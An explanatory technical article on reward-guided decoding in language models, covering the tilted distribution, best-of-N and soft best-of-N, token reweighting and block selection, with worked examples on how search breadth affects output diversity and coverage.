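# Reward-guided decoding in language models: search breadth and output diversity

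## How a reward model steers text generation, and what breadth and diversity mean

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it generates text. A second model, the reward model, scores candidate text, and the scores determine which candidates are kept. The language model's weights stay fixed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) attributes the interest in such methods to the cost of retraining, which developers can avoid by changing the reward model when they want different behaviour.

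Comparing more candidates usually raises the final answer's score. It can also leave the answers nearly alike, because the same kind of candidate keeps scoring highest. Whether that is a loss depends on what the answers are for and on how each paper defines similarity, since definitions vary considerably.

### Generating text one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and everything generated so far (the prefix), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

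π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual decoding rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It gives the same text on every run and can miss a likely sentence that opens with an unlikely word. Sampling rules draw the next token at random. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities first, top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. All of these change how varied the text is even without a reward model, so a comparison between two reward-guided methods means little if they ran at different temperatures.

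In reward-guided decoding, the "base model" is the model that the reward model steers. Elsewhere, the term often means a model that has only been pretrained, but here the base model has often been fine-tuned already.

### Reward models, process reward models and value functions

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common recipe. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then fits the scores r so that

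P(answer i beats answer j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Only differences count: adding ten to every score changes nothing.

The reward model's score approximates the true reward, which is the quality someone actually wants, such as correctness or helpfulness. The approximation can be rough. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), an early method that adds a reward to each candidate token's score, used a reward model that agreed with held-out human preferences in 74.58% of comparisons.

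A reward model of this kind scores finished answers. An outcome reward model, trained on answers labeled right or wrong, predicts only whether the final answer is correct. To steer a text halfway through, a method needs a score for a prefix. A process reward model (PRM) rates the individual steps of an unfinished answer, whereas a value function gives the expected final outcome if the base model completes the prefix.

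A step's PRM score and its value can disagree. Suppose a solution to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 begins by rewriting it as x² = 5x − 6. The step is correct, so a PRM should rate it highly, but it makes no progress, and a weak model may get stuck there more often than after factoring. Conversely, a step can contain a mistake that the model nearly always corrects later, so its PRM score is low but its value is high. Value also depends on the base model, since a stronger model reaches a correct answer from more prefixes.

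*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction, in which a PRM checks the current step and a value model predicts the eventual outcome. Usage in the field is looser, so how a scorer's training labels were produced is a better guide to what it measures than its name. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers define PRMs as value functions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) trained what it calls a PRM by having the base model complete solutions from each intermediate step and using the success rate as the label, so its scores are value estimates.

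### The tilted distribution

Given a reward, the obvious goal is to maximize its expected value. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best distribution for this goal puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on the tied answers if there are several. The goal itself causes this collapse, so even a perfect reward model would not prevent it.

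The standard remedy charges a price for moving away from the base model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_base(y) )

The KL divergence of the new distribution π from the base model is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under π than under the base model. It is zero only when the two distributions match.

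Limiting KL divergence keeps a method close to the base model, but KL divergence does not measure diversity. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the base model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. A new distribution that splits evenly between them has a divergence of 0.5·log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 with natural logarithms. The divergence is log(1/0.2), about 1.61, for a distribution that always gives B, and log(1/0.8), again about 0.22, for one that always gives A. The even split and the complete collapse onto A are therefore exactly the same distance from the base model.

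The regularised goal is to find the π that maximises expected reward minus (1/β) times the KL divergence, where a larger β means a weaker pull back towards the base model. The solution takes a few lines. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact proof, here with x left out of the notation. First move the reward inside the logarithm:

Σ π(y)·r(y) − (1/β)·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_base(y) ) = −(1/β)·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / (π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y))) )

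The term π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y)) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Call its sum Z, and let π_β(y) = π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z. Substituting gives

−(1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_β) + (1/β)·log Z

The second part does not depend on π. The first part is never positive, and it reaches zero only at π = π_β. The unique optimum is therefore the tilted distribution,

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y))

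*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses this form. Many other papers put β in front of the KL term, so their β equals 1/β here and a large value has the opposite effect.

In the earlier example with two answers, suppose A has reward 0, B has reward 1, and β = log 4, so that exp(β) = 4. The weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for B, so the tilted distribution gives each answer a probability of 0.5. This distribution scores 0.34 on the regularised goal, compared with 0.20 for the base model and −0.16 for always answering B. With β = log 400, B gets 99% of the probability.

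Tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers with equal reward, so it neither adds nor removes variety among them. An answer with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tilting, however high its reward.

Sampling from the tilted distribution and searching for the highest reward are different tasks. In the example, a perfect search returns B on every run, while a perfect sampler at β = log 4 returns B half the time. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, argue for treating guided generation as sampling, partly because sampling seems to hold up better when the scorer makes errors. They also construct a case in which an algorithm built to maximise reward gets less reward than one built to sample.

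Exact sampling is usually intractable because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Generating token by token does not avoid this problem, since the correct probability for the next token depends on the rewards of all the completions that could follow it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a value function would solve it. If V(prefix) is the average of exp(β·r) over the base model's completions of that prefix, then choosing each token with probability proportional to its base probability times V of the extended prefix samples the tilted distribution exactly. But V is usually intractable too, so practical methods rely on approximations. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a target distribution that fails to capture what people want and a procedure that fails to reach the target. Either failure could produce a narrow set of outputs.

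### The two parts of search breadth

A method's search breadth is both the size of its candidate pool and the number of candidates it carries forward. The candidate pool is the set of whole or partial answers the method compares at one selection. Best-of-N generates N complete answers and returns the highest-scoring one, so its pool size is N and it has nothing to carry forward. The greedy version of *ARGS* compares ten or forty possible next tokens and keeps one.

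Papers on beam search, which repeatedly extends several prefixes and drops the low-scoring ones, use "beam width" for different quantities. In the experiments in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), a width of 4 means that four prefixes survive and each produces four continuations, for a pool of 16. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the width is the number of continuations per surviving prefix, so a search with a width of 4 and a budget of 256 keeps 64 prefixes, sixteen times as many. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids the confusion by using separate symbols for prefixes retained, samples per prefix and total samples drawn.

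### Pool diversity, output diversity and what they are for

A large pool of candidates can still have little variety. Pool diversity is how much the candidates differ before selection. Output diversity is how much the returned answers differ when the whole method runs again on the same prompt. Either can be high while the other is low. Best-of-N may compare 64 quite different stories but return the same style of story on every run, because the reward model scores that style highest. A beam search may have a pool of 16 near-copies that all descend from one early step, but return a different answer on the next run because that step came out differently.

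In mathematics and code, variety is mostly a means to a correct answer, and few users need that answer to differ between runs. If each candidate independently has a 0.3 probability of being correct, eight candidates include a correct one 94% of the time, while eight copies of a single candidate do so 30% of the time. *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) states as a theorem that a larger sample does not guarantee better results if its diversity falls. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) finds lower error rates after best-of-N when the candidates come from varied prompts.

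In open-ended writing, variety is part of what people want. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, with its fine-tuned versions, generating 16 outputs per prompt. On story prompts, the pretrained model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories and the fine-tuned ones about 2.6, but a language-model judge chose the fine-tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore helps someone who wants to read one story but probably hurts someone who wants sixteen ideas.

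To check whether narrowing was useful, the same study measured diversity among all outputs and then among only the correct ones. On a benchmark of checkable instructions, 83.4% of the drop in diversity remained when only correct outputs were counted. On short programming tasks, 38% remained, so most of the lost diversity there came from incorrect outputs. These losses come from fine-tuning, not decoding, but the test applies to any method whose outputs can be marked right or wrong.

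### Measuring diversity and coverage

The most common measure of diversity, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) computes it over ten outputs to the same prompt. Longer texts repeat more words, so the paper also reports a variant that corrects for length.

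Neither version measures meaning. "The answer is 12" and "We get twelve" share no words, so their distinct-1 is a perfect 1.0. "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 15" have five different words out of eight, or 0.63, so a paraphrase scores higher than a real disagreement. The same problem appears in real model outputs. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the length-corrected score rose from 0.23 for the pretrained model to 0.80 for its reasoning-tuned descendant, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for unusual n-grams during training on mathematics often earned the reward by switching language or by commenting on how hard the problem was.

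In the literature on reward-guided decoding, a claim of high diversity may only mean that a text does not repeat itself. The "diversity" score in *ARGS* multiplies the shares of unique two-, three- and four-word sequences within a single text. The greedy version of *ARGS* is deterministic, so its output diversity is zero regardless of that score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) still uses the same measure.

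Measures of diversity in meaning usually convert each output into a vector, called an embedding, and average the distances between pairs. Rewording an output has little effect on these distances, but two proofs may also have similar embeddings when a single wrong sign invalidates one of them.

For problems with a definite answer, one way to measure diversity is to count the distinct final answers. This count ignores different routes to the same answer, and it gives an error that appears once the same weight as an answer that appears half the time. Entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is each answer's share of the runs, accounts for how often each answer appears. Ten runs split evenly between two answers have an entropy of 0.69, while ten split nine to one have 0.33, although the count is two in both cases. Entropy doesn't measure which answer is correct or how different the answers are.

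For free text, both measures need a rule for what counts as the same answer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten responses per question from a 14-billion-parameter model and grouped them by overlapping word pairs. It found an average of 3.58 groups at temperature 1.0 and 2.96 at 0.7. But grouping by word pairs can again count rewordings of the same answer as different answers. Some papers, such as *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), instead compute entropy over individual words, which is another measure of vocabulary.

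Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, that problem contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average. In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k of the n, picked at random, include a correct one: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 answers per problem and reports the whole pass@k curve, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

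Coverage increases with variety only when variety leads to a correct answer, which suits mathematics and code. It does not measure whether the correct solutions differ from each other, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes. It is also a weak measure of reliability. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) compare two hypothetical models. One solves every problem half the time, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at ten attempts the first reaches 0.999 and the second stays at 0.5. When the number of attempts, k, is very large, coverage mostly reflects luck. On one set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, a 7-billion-parameter model reached full coverage after 8,192 attempts. Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Across five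 kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem, the same model solved 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8.

With reward-guided methods, coverage also depends on which answers are counted. Coverage of the candidate pool limits what selection can achieve, since no scorer can pick a correct answer that is absent from the pool. Measuring coverage of the returned answers requires running the whole method k times, and this coverage can be far lower if every run returns the same answer.

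Most experiments use open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the effects may differ in size in much larger models. Geuter and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Dalal and colleagues used three with 7 or 8 billion. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* is an exception, as it used a version of the closed model PaLM 2. Computing time is one reason for the small scale. At a beam width of 4, a single run on one subject took Dalal and colleagues about a week on one GPU.

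## Selecting among complete answers: best-of-N and soft best-of-N

The simplest reward-guided methods sample several complete answers from the base model and use the reward model only to choose which one to return. Generation itself is unchanged, so any change in diversity comes from that choice.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has three steps:

1. Draw N answers to the same prompt independently from the base model.
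2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score changes nothing. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this to derive the exact probability of each answer. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N candidates do, which has probability F(y)^N. If no two answers tie, then

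π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Best-of-N can only return an answer that is among its N samples, so it returns any given answer with at most N times that answer's probability under the base model.

Papers have often given the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model as exactly log N − (N−1)/N. The formula comes from thinking about ranks. If no single answer has a noticeable probability, the rank u of a random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rank of the winner has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is then the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over winners. The average of log u over winners is −1/N, which gives log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general this is only an upper bound:

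KL(π_N ‖ π_base) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

The bound is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that a pool rarely contains duplicates, as with long texts. It can be far too high when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69), but the bound increases without limit as the pool grows.

The bound is 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64, while the gains flatten out over the same range. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the base model at most N/(N+1) of the time, because each of N+1 independent samples is equally likely to be the best. This limit is 80%, 94% and 98% for the same three values of N.

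These wins are measured by the reward model's scores. On grade-school mathematics, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* that the selected answer's score kept rising as N increased, while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

### A worked example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, which the base model gives with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The reward model ranks them from A (worst) to D (best). Best-of-N returns D if at least one of the N candidates is D, which has probability 1 − 0.9^N. The formula above gives the other probabilities. Entropy here is in nats (natural logarithms).

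| N | Distinct answers in the pool, on average | Chance of returning D | Output entropy | KL from base model | Upper bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 0.34 | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 3.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.00 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

As N increases, the pool of sampled answers becomes more varied, but the method's output becomes less varied. At N = 16, the pool usually contains all four answers, yet the method returns D about 80% of the time.

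However, a larger pool is more varied only if diversity is measured by counting distinct answers. Because the draws are independent, any two candidates differ with probability 0.7 regardless of N. Embedding-based measures, which average the distance between pairs, would therefore show no increase in the pool's diversity as N grows.

The output doesn't narrow steadily either. At N = 2 its entropy is 1.34, higher than the base model's, because selection first takes probability away from A, the most common answer and the worst. If the order of the rewards were reversed, making A the best answer, entropy would drop to 0.89 at N = 2. How quickly best-of-N narrows the output therefore depends on whether the reward model ranks the answers in a similar order to the base model.

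### Soft best-of-N

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, replace the last step with a weighted lottery. The method draws and scores N answers as before, then picks candidate i with probability

exp(β·r_i) / (exp(β·r_1) + … + exp(β·r_N))

At β = 0, every candidate has the same chance of being selected, so the result is a sample from the base model. As β grows, soft best-of-N approaches ordinary best-of-N. Unlike ordinary best-of-N, it depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, so a value of β is hard to interpret unless the scale of the rewards is known.

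For a fixed β, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as the pool grows. The probability of returning y works out as

π_base(y) · exp(β·r(y)) · E[1 / (average of exp(β·r) over a pool containing y)]

where E averages over the other N−1 candidates. The tilted distribution has the same first two factors, divided by Z, which is the average of exp(β·r) over everything the base model might write. Soft best-of-N in effect estimates Z from its own pool, and a larger pool gives a better estimate. Verdun and colleagues turn this into a bound, which Geuter and colleagues state in this form:

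KL(π_β ‖ π_β,N) ≤ log(1 + Var[exp(β·r)] / (N · E[exp(β·r)]²))

Here π_β is the tilted distribution, π_β,N is the output distribution of soft best-of-N, and the mean and variance are over samples from the base model. For large N, the bound shrinks as 1/N. Verdun and colleagues show that this rate cannot be improved in general.

Guaranteeing a small divergence can still require many samples. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound simplifies to sinh²(β/2)/N, so guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes 14 samples at β = 2 but about 55,000 at β = 10. Fewer may be enough in practice because the bound covers the worst case.

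The four-answer example now needs actual rewards, so let A, B, C and D score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Let β = log 4, so that each extra point multiplies an answer's weight by four. The weights are then 1, 4, 16 and 64. Multiplying them by the base probabilities and renormalising gives a tilted distribution of 0.04, 0.11, 0.29 and 0.57.

| N | Chance of returning D | Output entropy | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
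| 1 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.31 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 1.13 | 0.73 |
| Limit as N grows | 0.57 | 1.04 | 0.90 |

With soft best-of-N, entropy falls no lower than 1.04 as the pool grows, whereas with ordinary best-of-N it continues towards zero. However, soft best-of-N returns the best answer only 57% of the time, even with an unlimited pool. It may therefore be a good choice for story ideas, but it is a poor one for a sum with a single correct result. Doubling β to log 16 lowers the final entropy to 0.41.

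The bound from Verdun and colleagues is loose here. At N = 16, it limits the divergence between the tilted distribution and the output distribution to 0.16, but the actual divergence is about 0.015.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that, at every N, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the base model is at most that of the tilted distribution, which is 0.90 in the example. As N grows, an earlier bound that uses only N and the range of the rewards approaches β times that range, which is 4.16 in the example.

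Their paper also gives a way to estimate the drift without knowing the probability of any answer. The estimate for one pool is log N minus the entropy of the selection probabilities within that pool. It is zero if all candidates are equally likely to be selected and log N if one candidate is certain to be selected. The average over many pools is an upper bound on the method's KL divergence from the base model, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than log 2.

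However, a ceiling on KL divergence doesn't guarantee diversity. At N = 4, the output has a KL divergence of 0.32 from the base model and is slightly more diverse than the base model's output. The same β can also have very different effects on different prompts. Using a set of eight outcomes, Phan and colleagues kept the base model and the range of rewards fixed and changed only which outcomes scored highly. The output stayed fairly close to the base model when the reward favoured common outcomes, but moved much further away when it favoured rare ones.

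### Changing the base model's temperature as well

Soft best-of-N has one setting for how strongly the reward counts. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second, α, for how strongly the base model's own preferences count. The target becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^α · exp(β·r(x,y))

With α = 1, this is the usual tilted distribution. A larger α gives more weight to answers that are likely under the base model, α = 0 removes the effect of the base model's probabilities, and a negative α favours unlikely answers. The exponent applies to the probability of a whole answer, so it differs from temperature, which reshapes the probabilities for each token.

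In practice, the candidates still come from the unmodified base model. The method only adds (α − 1)·log π_base(y|x) to each candidate's weighted reward before randomly selecting one, so it changes the diversity of the outputs but not of the candidate pool.

Raising α can either lower or raise the entropy. In the four-answer example without any reward, raising α from 1 to 2 sharpens the distribution, which lowers its entropy from 1.28 to 1.08. With the reward at β = log 4, the same change raises the entropy of the target from 1.04 to 1.27. This happens because the base model gives A the highest probability, while the reward model gives D the highest score. The reward has the stronger effect at α = 1, so giving the base model more weight makes the target probabilities more even.

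Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, not diversity. Their first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, and LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Each question has at most five options, so they could compute the target distribution exactly instead of sampling a pool. They paired the model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, and fitted α and β on 200 questions. Sampling from the base model alone gave the right answer 63.4% of the time, and always taking its most probable answer raised this to 66.1%. The fitted combination generally beat either model alone. The best α was close to zero with a very accurate reward model and larger with a moderately accurate one. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the level of guessing, the best β was negative, because a high score was then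 evidence that an answer was wrong.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers per problem, and all four scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. The method fitted one weight per model on 200 problems. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200.

| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best of the best-of-N baselines | Fitted weights, random choice | Fitted weights, top score |
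|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing among many answers, and the fitted weights add at most about three points. Always taking the top-scoring answer beats the random choice in every row, which makes sense when only correctness counts. For the two weakest models, Phi-3.5-mini's scores received by far the largest weight, so much of the gain probably comes from a stronger model judging a weaker one's work. Because this experiment changes four weights at once, it cannot isolate the effect of temperature. The evidence for α comes mainly from the ScienceQA experiment, where Wang and colleagues also fitted versions with α fixed at 1.

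### Measured reward and lexical diversity

Few papers report both reward and diversity for best-of-N, but *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in varying order, rather than writing from left to right. Best-of-N works the same way with them because it only needs finished texts, but the paper's figures may not carry over to ordinary language models.

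Yu and colleagues generated 20 continuations of 128 tokens for each of 15 prompts, using four rewards. One rewarded toxic text, to test how far steering could go. The perplexity reward favoured text to which another language model, GPT-2, assigned high probability. The table compares a single sample with best-of-16 and gives distinct-1 (single words) and distinct-2 (word pairs) as percentages.

| Reward | Score | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
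|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 25.6 → 77.6 | 63.6 → 63.0 | 92.6 → 92.5 |
| Positive sentiment | 12.4 → 65.6 | 63.6 → 62.3 | 92.6 → 92.6 |
| Toxicity | 0.9 → 11.1 | 63.6 → 83.6 | 92.6 → 94.4 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 80.6 → 42.5 | 63.6 → 42.4 | 92.6 → 59.3 |

When the reward was grammar or sentiment, the score rose steeply and vocabulary barely changed. When it was perplexity, distinct-2 fell by a third, probably because repetitive text is easy to predict and so earns a higher reward.

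These numbers should be read with some caution. Distinct-2 under the perplexity reward was still 88.3 at N = 6 but fell to 59.6 at N = 8, while distinct-1 under the toxicity reward rose from 57.6 to 83.4. These changes are more abrupt than one would expect from adding two candidates. Several rows for the paper's own search method, TReASURe, also match rows for other methods exactly, which looks like a copying error. The table therefore can't support a comparison of TReASURe's diversity with that of best-of-N.

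For ordinary language models, *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) compared single samples with best-of-2 on Llama-3.1-8B, using two methods of marking text as machine-written. With best-of-2, the share of distinct words across all outputs rose slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103 with one method and from 0.103 to 0.106 with the other. The paper interprets this as a sign that selection preserves variety. But a pool of two is too small to test whether selection reduces variety, since best-of-2 raises the entropy even in the four-answer example. Counting words across a whole dataset also captures the variety of the prompts, so a method that gave the same answer to each prompt on every run could still score well.

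*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), which uses best-of-N as a baseline on a masked diffusion model, has a similar gap because it counts distinct three-word sequences within each text. None of these three measurements shows how entropy or meaning changes when best-of-N runs repeatedly on one prompt, which is what the worked example describes.

### What the base model can supply

Selection cannot return an answer that is missing from the pool. If the base model gives an answer with probability p, N samples contain it N·p times on average, so it takes about 1/p samples to expect it once. For p = 0.001, a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing the answer, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 samples. Verdun and colleagues give the same threshold, N > 1/p, for approximating a target that puts nearly all its probability on the single best answer.

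The relevant p is usually the combined probability of all acceptable answers, which can be much higher than that of any one text, since a proof, for example, may have thousands of correct wordings. Best-of-N needs many samples when the base model rarely produces a good answer. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-N is optimal for win rate when N is well tuned, but they also find that N must be very large if the base model puts much less probability on high-reward answers than the model it is meant to match.

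Neither β nor α removes this limit, because both only reweight the candidates already in the pool. Drawing more samples may also add little variety. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* notes that repeated samples from one prompt often fall into a single cluster of similar solutions. If the correct approach lies outside that cluster, its p is tiny.

Long answers make the problem worse. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 50% chance of being correct. A complete answer is right with probability 1/1,024, so four complete answers include a right one about 0.4% of the time. If a scorer could reliably recognise a correct step, drawing four candidates for each step and keeping a correct one would succeed 94% of the time per step and 52% of the time overall, for about the same amount of generated text. Verdun and colleagues analyse a similar simplified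 model, in which the parts of an answer are independent and their rewards average out, and find that selecting whole blocks becomes less efficient as the blocks get longer. Real text fits these assumptions less well, and scoring a step is harder than scoring a finished answer.

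## Scoring and pruning partial answers: token reweighting, block selection and beam search

A method that scores unfinished answers can drop a poor start without generating the rest of the answer. But it relies on scores for incomplete text, and it can never return to a prefix it has dropped. Such methods differ mainly in how much text they generate between selections: one token, a block of tokens or a reasoning step.

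### Reweighting tokens

ARGS scores each candidate v for the next token as

score(v) = log π_base(v | prefix) + w·r(prefix + v)

where r is the reward model's score for the prefix with v appended, and w sets how much the reward counts. The candidates are the k most probable tokens. Suppose w = 1.5 and two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The first leads by log 3, or 1.10, so the second wins only if its reward is at least 0.73 higher.

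The greedy version takes the top-scoring token, while the stochastic version samples tokens in proportion to exp(score/τ), where τ is a temperature. In tests by Khanov and colleagues, the greedy version earned a higher average reward (6.87 against 6.56), but the stochastic version had a higher within-text diversity score (0.772 against 0.670). Raising w increased the reward at first, then reduced it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours tokens that score well immediately but lead to worse continuations. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 40 changed little, probably because the reward rarely makes up for the low probability of the added tokens.

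ARGS needs one reward-model call per candidate per token, so a 128-token answer with k = 40 candidates per token takes 5,120 calls. It remains a common baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for example, runs it with 25 candidates per token.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a value function V, trained to predict the expected final reward. Its token-level method samples each token in proportion to π_base·exp(λ·V), where λ plays the role of β.

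This only approximates the tilted distribution. Exact sampling needs the average of exp(β·r), whereas Controlled Decoding uses exp(β × average reward). Suppose one prefix leads to rewards of 0 and 2 with equal probability, and another always leads to 1. Controlled Decoding weights them equally because their average rewards are the same. With β = log 4, however, the average of exp(β·r) is 8.5 for the first and 4 for the second. If the base model gives both prefixes the same probability, the first has a 68% probability under the tilted distribution.

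### Reward models on unfinished text

ARGS uses an ordinary reward model, which is trained only to compare finished answers. This training doesn't determine how the model should score a partial answer, and Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that the resulting scores can be arbitrary.

One remedy is to train on prefixes too, labeling a prefix as the winner whenever the full answer it came from won. Rashid and colleagues prove that this can lead the model to score the opening of a better answer below that of a worse one. Suppose the best answer beats a mediocre one, the mediocre one beats two bad ones, and both bad answers start with the same words as the best one. The opening of the best answer has then lost two of three comparisons against the opening of the mediocre one, so the trained model scores it lower.

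Their second counterexample concerns Controlled Decoding. One opening leads with equal probability to an answer worth 6 or one worth −6, so its expected reward is 0. Another always leads to an answer worth 4. Controlled Decoding ranks the second opening higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how the rest of the answer is generated. The second opening is better if the base model continues unaided, because a guaranteed reward of 4 beats an average of 0. The first is better if later selections can reliably steer towards the answer worth 6. The tilted distribution also favours the first opening once β exceeds about 0.34. At β = 1, the average of exp(β·r) is about 202 for the first opening and 55 for the second.

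Rashid and colleagues propose FaRMA, which trains the score of a prefix to match the highest score among its one-token extensions. With perfect training, each prefix has the same score as the highest-scoring answer it can lead to, and even a greedy search on these scores finds that answer. But that answer may be one that the base model would almost never write or that the reward model overrates.

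FaRMA also needs much less computation, because one call scores every token in the vocabulary. In a test on 100 prompts for summarizing Reddit posts, its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.46 for ARGS and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding, with standard errors of around 0.16. FaRMA took 5 minutes, while the other two took about 30.

### Selecting blocks and segments

Mudgal and colleagues also tried scoring larger units. Their blockwise best-of-K method draws K continuations of M tokens from the base model, keeps only the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats from there.

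When the reward was response length, block selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-level control barely beat the baselines, and block selection did substantially better. Best-of-K still gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

Fixed-length blocks can break off in the middle of a phrase. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, which instead ends a segment where the entropy of the next token rises above a threshold, since uncertainty tends to jump when a new unit of meaning begins. CARDS draws one segment at a time and accepts it with probability exp((r − τ)/β), capped at 1, where r is the reward and τ is a target score that rises over the course of the answer. A smaller β makes the rule stricter. CARDS therefore keeps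 the first segment that passes this test, not the best of several. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it needed 873 model calls per answer, compared with 2,580 for best-of-20 and 5,248 for ARGS.

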